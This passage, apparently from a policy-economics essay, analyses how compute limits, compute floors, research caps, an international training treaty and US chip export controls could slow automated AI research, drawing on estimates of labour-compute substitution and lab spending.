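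The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and Forethought says these five probably best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before anyone had worked with agents that could code alone for hours.

Davidson reaches a similar range for σ by working back from how much he thinks AI research could speed up. Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which in his version of the formula caps AI research at roughly six times its current pace even with unlimited superhuman researchers. He finds any cap below ten times implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. His argument relies heavily on intuition about what such researchers could do, but he has good reasons not to use the manufacturing estimate. Those studies typically cover cases where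 the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and their workers don't become smarter or think faster.

A commenter on Davidson's post uses the field's history to argue against low values of σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and frontier research labour by perhaps three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now and extra chips should be nearly worthless, yet labs keep buying them. Davidson accepts this as an argument against the simple formula, but he thinks it is weaker if the formula uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute, because that number has changed much less.

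The most practical objection to all the low estimates is that labs can learn to run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this as a factor, x. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000, and they can run 1,000 useful experiments on the same chips instead of one. A lab that lost half its compute but doubled x could run as many useful experiments as before. Chinese labs with limited access to advanced chips have had the same incentive to use less compute per experiment.

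One of the biggest disagreements among the researchers Forethought interviewed was over how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments were run at smaller scales wherever possible. One thought it would go 5% faster, and another thought it would go ten times as fast. They also said that a lab that tested ideas only on small models could reject a good one. For example, training a model on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

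*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), based on work by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab, gives some evidence that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a lab limited to small experiments would mostly find the less valuable improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that algorithmic progress has historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the compute bottleneck could ease as research continues. That doesn't help if a lab needs experiments close to the size of its newest models, because those models grow too. But Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithmic progress has not slowed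 down.

Anthropic's experience offers another hint about σ. If METR is right that the company's overall pace has about doubled, Ajeya Cotra's estimate implies that its research into better methods runs 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, extra labour alone cannot more than double output. Tripling it would require a σ of at least 0.6, unless something other than AI labour produced much of the gain.

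Most of this evidence suggests that σ is somewhat below 1, but none of it is strong. At σ = 0.8, the tenfold rise in labour in the example would raise output to about 2.7 times its original level. From that level, removing the agents would cut output by 63%, and halving the compute for experiments would cut it by 37%.

### Limits to working in parallel

When σ is 1 or more, the formula oddly implies that a lab with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this breaks down when the number of AI researchers grows explosively. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements,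 and some of these steps must wait for others.

AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do little to shorten a single run. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. Trammell models useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up the work. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example of such technology.

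He describes three possible outcomes once AI can do all the research. If coordination improves as fast as the inputs grow, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the underlying technology, research still accelerates without limit, but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it keep accelerating.

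A lab with more AI agents than it can coordinate could lose half of them and barely slow down, because it would drop the ones doing redundant work. A rule that only reduced the number of agents might therefore achieve very little, even if a complete ban would set the lab back by months. Compute cuts could also have little effect if many of the lab's experiments were near-duplicates.

But Trammell doesn't claim that labs have reached this point. He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Agents should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and logs immediately. Their main weakness for now is that they think alike. He suggests Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum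 mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

Economists have barely studied the size of the effect. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Ho and Whitfill also argue for experiments, because they think economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data.

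Models commonly include a milder version of the problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress depends on research output raised to a power, λ, which is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If λ were 0.5, the 45% loss of output in the first example would slow progress by only 26%, and the 77% loss would slow it by 52%. λ reduces the effect of cuts in compute in the same way.

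Agents' work may also get harder over time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and starts from the widespread observation that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, a lab that lost its agents after they had made the easy improvements would lose less than its past speedup suggests. The argument is weak when applied to future models, though, because better agents might be able to make the harder improvements.

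### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of agents. In practice, better models speed up research, which produces better models, so a restriction could slow progress much more if it interrupted that loop at the right time.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort rises when models get more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is enough to make the next one faster.

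They set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each seemed to be tripling every year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

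To see how far labs are from self-sustaining acceleration, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and the economists think fourfold is very likely too high. On these figures, the acceleration was not self-sustaining, although they expect that the gain per point has been rising.

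The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 paper, and the same review lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year. The newer figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. Research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

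Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, AI labour cannot cause runaway progress by itself, because the fixed compute limits how much it can contribute. Davidson replies that this limit can rise, because better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

If the loop is below the threshold, freezing a lab's compute and staff at their current levels would be enough to slow progress over time. If the loop is above the threshold, the lab could keep accelerating despite the freeze, using the chips it already had. Limiting AI labour would then be more attractive, because it weakens the link between better models and faster research. Cutting compute could weaken the same link, because the agents also need chips.

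### Agents run on chips too

In the first example, halving K did not reduce the number of agents running. That is realistic only if a rule limits experiments alone. A cap on all research compute, or a compute floor that reserves chips for other uses, would also leave fewer chips for running agents.

AI labour is taking up a growing share of research compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They had no figures for the share itself, at OpenAI or anywhere else, and assume that labs still spend little on AI labour compared with researchers or experiments.

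The effect on the example is large. Suppose that people supply 1 of the 10 units of labour and agents the other 9, and that the lab divides its compute between agents and experiments in whatever way gives the most output, leaving training runs aside. The losses are then as follows:

| Restriction | Loss at σ = 0.5 | Loss at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve experiment compute, keep all agents | 48% | 14% |
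| Halve compute for experiments and agents together | 50% | 46% |
| Remove the agents and leave their chips idle | 45% | 77% |
| Remove the agents and use their chips for experiments | 43% | 49% |

Halving all compute now cuts output by about half, whichever value of σ is right, because it halves nearly every input except the human staff. Removing the agents reduces output by less than before, since the lab can reuse their chips. The effects of the two measures are much closer than in the first table, so a government that didn't know σ would take less of a risk by capping all compute than by capping only the compute used for experiments.

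These results depend on the lab having divided its compute well. In the example, the best division gives agents about 8% of the compute at σ = 0.5 and about 74% at σ = 2, so the real share would help in estimating σ if labs published it. A low share would suggest that compute and labour are complements, unless labs were still adjusting to what their agents can do. A 100-fold rise in six months suggests that OpenAI was still adjusting.

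A ban on agents would also slow research more than the last row indicates if people couldn't use the extra chips. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that the time it takes to write code usually limits small experiments. People who had to write that code themselves again might leave many of the chips idle.

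## Limits on the compute labs may spend on research

A government that caps research compute also has to decide what labs should do with the chips this frees up. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have labs use most of those chips to serve customers and most of the rest for safety research.

### Compute floors

Under the group's proposal, a lab would have to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, though it could donate the safety share to outside non-profits instead. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the lab's own AI agents. Auditors inside the labs would check the split. The government would adjust the minimums based on how quickly the models improved on a measure such as the ECI.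 The group calls its ideas tentative and spent about a week on them, so the percentages are only examples.

The simplest version sets the floor for external inference at 100%. A lab could run its finished models for customers but could not train new ones or run experiments, and any chips not needed to serve customers would sit idle. This amounts to a pause, which the AI Futures Project sees as a stopgap until the government can enforce something more flexible. Some progress would continue. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a lab that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance.

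Under either version, a lab might try to get research done on the compute it sells. For example, a friendly customer could run the lab's model on thousands of programming problems, grade the answers and sell the best ones back as training data. All that compute would officially count as external inference. The group therefore wants labs to agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone else, and not to train on customers' data or other records they keep from serving customers.

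The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish the results of everything they run on the minimum share of compute reserved for safety research, along with most of the code. Auditors would then only need to check that the lab had published the work, and regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety research. That decision would be very difficult, because labs know more about the work than regulators do and much of it improves both safety and capabilities. A lab that used the reserved compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors.

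This deterrent is probably weaker than it sounds, because the lab has to spend the 25% anyway. It might still pick projects that improve its own models, especially if rivals with different systems would benefit less. Published improvements could also speed up the whole field. To limit this risk, the group would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough that it would not matter much if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The floor would rise to 25% only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research without too much capabilities progress.

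Labs might also keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions.

### How much research compute labs would lose

Anthropic's stock market filing provides the best recent figures on how a frontier lab divides its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving paying customers and about 7% on free access to Claude, leaving at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, for training, research and internal use. That share was lower in the first half of 2025, at about 51% or more, even though Anthropic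 had far less revenue then.

OpenAI's split was similar in 2024. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it (about 71%) on research and development and $2 billion on inference.

A 70% floor would therefore force a lab like Anthropic to spend more than twice as much of its compute on customers. Anthropic could probably find the customers, at least at first, because it says demand exceeds its available compute. The table below applies the floors to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026. The middle row includes the AI Futures Project's assumption that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the lab's compute would.

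| Rule | Share advancing capabilities | Half-year spending | Cut from $5.93 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% external inference only | 30% | $2.7 billion | 55% |
| Both floors, with some leakage from safety work | 10% | $0.9 billion | 85% |
| Both floors, with no leakage | 5% | $0.45 billion | 92% |

The actual cut to capabilities research would be somewhat smaller, because the $5.93 billion also includes Anthropic's existing safety research and its use of Claude for ordinary office work. The leakage assumption matters more, because if labs turned all of their safety compute into better models, the two floors together would have no more effect than the 70% floor alone.

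Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI had only 5% of its compute to share out, so this growth would soon have to take compute from experiments and training runs.

### The projected slowdown

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, to test the floors, assuming they take effect once AI can fully automate software engineering. It calls this milestone Automated Coder and describes it as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The project members' median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The members are confident that aggressive pacing would be good by then, but they disagree about whether it would be good now.

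In simulations with the AI Futures Model, a company that loses 90% of its compute for experiments, agents and training takes about six times as long to get from one capability level to another (80% range of 3.5 to 8 times). The slowdown is less than tenfold because research output falls by less than compute does. But a company with fewer chips also needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and these get harder to find.

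Reducing research from 66% of a lab's compute to 10% is a smaller cut, by a factor of 6.6. If the slowdown scales smoothly with the size of the cut, progress would be about 4.3 times slower. The 70% floor alone would make it about 1.8 times slower. In one of its examples, the AI Futures Project assumes that labs at full speed would need 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If progress were 4.3 times slower, this would take about six and a half years.

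A five-year delay is much longer than the measured speedup from AI tools would suggest, because the floors also take away most of the compute for experiments and training. The figure is rough because the simulations depend heavily on how fast algorithms are improving today and on a poll in which researchers estimated how much experiments matter. The simulations also keep the company's compute constant after the cut.

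The United States is unlikely to keep such a rule in place for six years on its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, so it thinks a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most. The rule might also take too long to put in place. The group believes the government could require labs to slow down today with little setup, but a commenter on its post replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

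The group also worries that its own floors, because they set a fixed share, would add most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak. Almost any constant slowdown would do this if progress accelerates. For example, if the first half of the progress takes 12 months at full speed and the second half takes three, going five times slower adds 48 months to the first half and only 12 to the second. The group would much prefer to have the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. More of the slowing from a model-age rule would come at high capability levels.

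For the same reason, the AI Futures Project would ideally replace the floors with a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. Labs could then move faster whenever they had good evidence that it was safe. But the group admits that such estimates are subjective, that companies would lobby the assessors, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a percentage of compute is much less open to these problems.

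### When total compute keeps growing

A limit set as a fixed share of a lab's compute allows more research every year if the lab keeps buying chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. It estimates that this spending grows fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports a matching increase in the company's own figures, with compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter 300% higher than a year earlier.

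If Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year, 10% of it would, after about 16 months, equal what the lab spent on the original 66% before the rule. With the 70% floor alone, research spending would recover in about seven months. At OpenAI's slower growth rate, recovery would take about 21 and nine months, respectively. Anthropic's research spending would then be back at today's level, though still far below what it would have been without the floors.

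If total compute grows fourfold each year, the government would have to cut the 5% research share to 1.25% after one year and about 0.3% after two to hold research compute constant. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the floors as they measure progress, but the adjustments would have to be large and quick.

The floors might even encourage labs to buy more chips. Under the 70/25/5 split, every extra $14 of compute for customers allows a lab to spend another dollar on capabilities. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, so serving more customers could pay for some of the extra chips. The labs also don't yet use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025 and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.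 But investors might pay for fewer chips if they expected models to improve less, so the labs' compute might not keep growing this fast.

Better algorithms would let labs do more research with the compute they are allowed. The floors would prevent some of these improvements, because labs find many of them through the experiments that the floors restrict, but labs could still use ideas from other companies and universities. More efficient inference would be less of a problem, because the floor is a share of compute rather than a quantity of work for customers. A lab that halved the compute needed to serve its customers could not move the spare chips to research. It would have to serve more customers or leave the chips idle.

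Stockpiled data is harder to deal with. Before the rule starts, a lab could have its models produce and grade millions of answers, then train on them afterward with the limited compute the rule allows. This would help the lab more under the 70/25/5 split than during a full pause, when it couldn't train on anything until the pause ended. The proposed data rules cover purchases and customer data, but not data a lab made itself before the start date. A short notice period would at least limit how much data it could stockpile.

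### Fixed caps, taxes and thresholds

A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would not grow with the lab. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof suggests limiting how much compute each company can use for research and development in a year. A tax that rises as a company approaches the cap would discourage it from using its whole allowance, and a separate limit would stop it from using it all on one enormous training run. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they could manage faster progress safely.

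A tax on research compute lets labs go ahead with the research they value most and drop the rest. Its effect would fade as research became more valuable and labs grew willing to pay more, so the government would have to keep raising the rate. With a cap, the amount of research compute is more predictable than with a tax, but the economic damage is less predictable.

Limiting only the size of training runs would leave most of the research unrestricted. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab under such a limit could use its remaining compute to look for better methods, then use those methods to train a more capable model in a run of the permitted size.

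felipecalerof would count any compute that a company controls or pays for if the results benefit its research, including compute it rents from others to generate training data. This closes the same loophole as the ban on buying AI-generated data. But a lab could still label research as inference or split itself into several companies, each with its own cap. Company caps would also mainly restrict the leaders, which would help the companies behind them to catch up.

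The post also argues against a short pause imposed too early. If a six-month pause ends before models become dangerous, labs reach the dangerous stage later but may spend no more time there, and the compute overhang could make them go through it faster. felipecalerof prefers a cap that starts early and then rises slowly. Such a cap better addresses the AI Futures Project's worry about gaining time at the wrong stage, although nobody can reliably say when the dangerous stage begins.

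Under a plan the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in August 2026, no restrictions would apply until there was evidence of danger. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a lab crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that work to other uses. The lab could use them to serve more customers, build new applications, make its models safer or help society withstand their misuse.

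IFP would be content with much faster AI progress than today's, as long as jumps in capability like the one at Mythos did not come every day. It also thinks thresholds could help people with different forecasts agree. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever accelerate much has little reason to oppose a restriction that applies only if it does. Such a restriction is a sensible basis for a compromise, and more likely to win political support than a 70% floor that starts on a fixed date.

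But the plan leaves the thresholds and incentives to be decided later, so no one can calculate how much it would slow a lab. A threshold based on the speed of progress would also be difficult to set. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a recent speedup, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed none as of August 2026. Whether a rule took effect that summer might therefore have depended on which measure it used.

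For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory steps. These include more disclosure by labs and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would write guidelines on these risks. IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved harmless. It also worries that without preparation, public anger could lead to cruder restrictions, such as a ban on new data centres.

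### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop progress altogether until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which it thinks could take decades. By superintelligence it means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform:

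| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Companies could still run existing models for customers. The treaty body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

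Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the main limit on training compute a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. By then, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and had published the parameters of many of them. The treaty could not stop people from using those models, so the lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

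Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly two years, so breaking the ban with an undeclared cluster just below the limit would take a long time.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a legal training run just below 10²⁴ FLOP could, after two years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the newer estimate of tenfold a year, it could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Single discoveries can also greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by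 an estimated factor of 7.2.

The treaty also bans research into more capable general AI, because a lab could otherwise run as many small experiments as it liked below 10²² FLOP to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the ban narrow, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would interview these researchers and check that larger training runs used no new methods.

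Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the treaty would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. In particular, once a model can do a large part of AI research, running it may produce better algorithms that make up for the missing hardware, so governments would have to control inference as well as training. Anthropic may already be close to that point, given how much of its research Claude now leads by the company's own measure. The treaty's training limits would stop Anthropic from building a larger successor, but not from using its existing models to look for better methods. Preventing that would depend entirely on how well inspectors could enforce the research ban.

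## What chip export controls did to Chinese AI labs

The United States has limited Chinese AI labs' access to compute for four years, although no government has capped the research compute of its own labs. Chinese labs have kept releasing strong models throughout, so the case is useful evidence of how much a chip shortage slows research.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the controls, and has tightened them over time but reversed itself more than once. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives much of the history.

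| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to chips sent to other countries for companies based in China |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
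| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips abroad, and Nvidia confirms that it has stopped its licensed sales to China |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the newer generations have stayed off limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what went to US customers. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government also restricted imports because it wanted its companies to use domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were left in Hong Kong as a result, so the US controls were not the only cause of the shortage in 2026.

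The November rule covers chips in data centres anywhere in the world that rent out computing power to Chinese companies. It requires a licence once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides these companies with more than a set amount. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 750 similar chips would need about five months for one such run. A lab could in principle spread small experiments across several unconnected data centres below the limit, because they don't have to run in the same place.

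### Signs of a shortage

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates part of a discussion among some of China's best-known AI researchers at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought US compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, whereas for his side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

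That is close to the reverse of Anthropic's split. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of a US rival's compute and can spare 20% of it for research, while the rival uses 66% for research, as Anthropic does. The rival then has 33 times as much research compute, rather than ten times as much. Serving customers has the effect of a compute floor, though nobody planned it as one.

The models also show signs of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out four months earlier, is about 16 times as high, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. In its paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs".

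The company's next big model, V4-Pro, came out in April 2026. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, the small chunk of text that models process, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The main training run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is roughly half of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. The company then went back to Nvidia chips for training. When it released V4, DeepSeek warned that it would have trouble handling demand until Huawei shipped its newest systems in large numbers, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

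Price increases are weaker evidence of the controls' effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese developers raised prices and stopped selling unlimited subscriptions, but OpenAI and Anthropic also raised prices and limited usage, and the controls don't restrict which chips they can buy.

Chinese labs also have less money. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital both kept them short of compute. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Even without controls, Alibaba's largest American competitors would probably have had several times as much compute.

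### How the labs adapted

Lin thought that rich labs waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless, while poor labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. His team lacked the computing power to run every early experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this response to scarce computing power.

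Chinese labs have become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 13 points higher on the ECI than V3, released a year earlier, although Epoch estimates that it used only about 27% more training compute. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's reasoning ability partly to a larger computing budget, so better methods may not explain the whole gain. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much compute per token as V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For a lab that uses most of its chips to serve customers, this could free up chips for research.

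But training DeepSeek's V3 took about as much computing as standard formulas predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses these formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that the company reported. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so its American competitors can use them on far more chips.

Labs could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips as the US tightened controls on China. The 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited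 such rentals all along.

UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* reports the investment bank Jefferies' forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, or about $10 billion a year at that rate. If only half of the forecast loss came from chips meant for Chinese customers renting abroad, those chips would have brought in more than twice as much revenue as the licensed sales. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

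Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and other labs of using these chips. The patterns can at most identify the type of chip, not whether a lab used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in another country.

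Huawei makes the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 950PR is faster than the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, but slower than the H200, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 chips of the 950 series in 2026. The controls on chipmaking equipment also restrict this supply by limiting how many advanced chips Chinese factories can produce.

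Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, lets a lab benefit from compute that a competitor has already used. The lab also doesn't have to discover every method behind those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But nobody outside the three companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation.

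### How far behind they are

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so many estimates of the gap between Chinese and American labs compare open-weight models with closed American ones. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the gap in hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

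| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models, general capability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
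| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight Chinese models and the closed frontier, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch's four-month figure is the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than today's best open-weight model, so an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if its score is somewhat lower. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

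The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looks about as good as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI committed to in advance, some of them not public, it performs more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed labs don't always release their best models. Both would make Epoch's own estimate of the gap too low.

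AISI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released just under seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and it doesn't know whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

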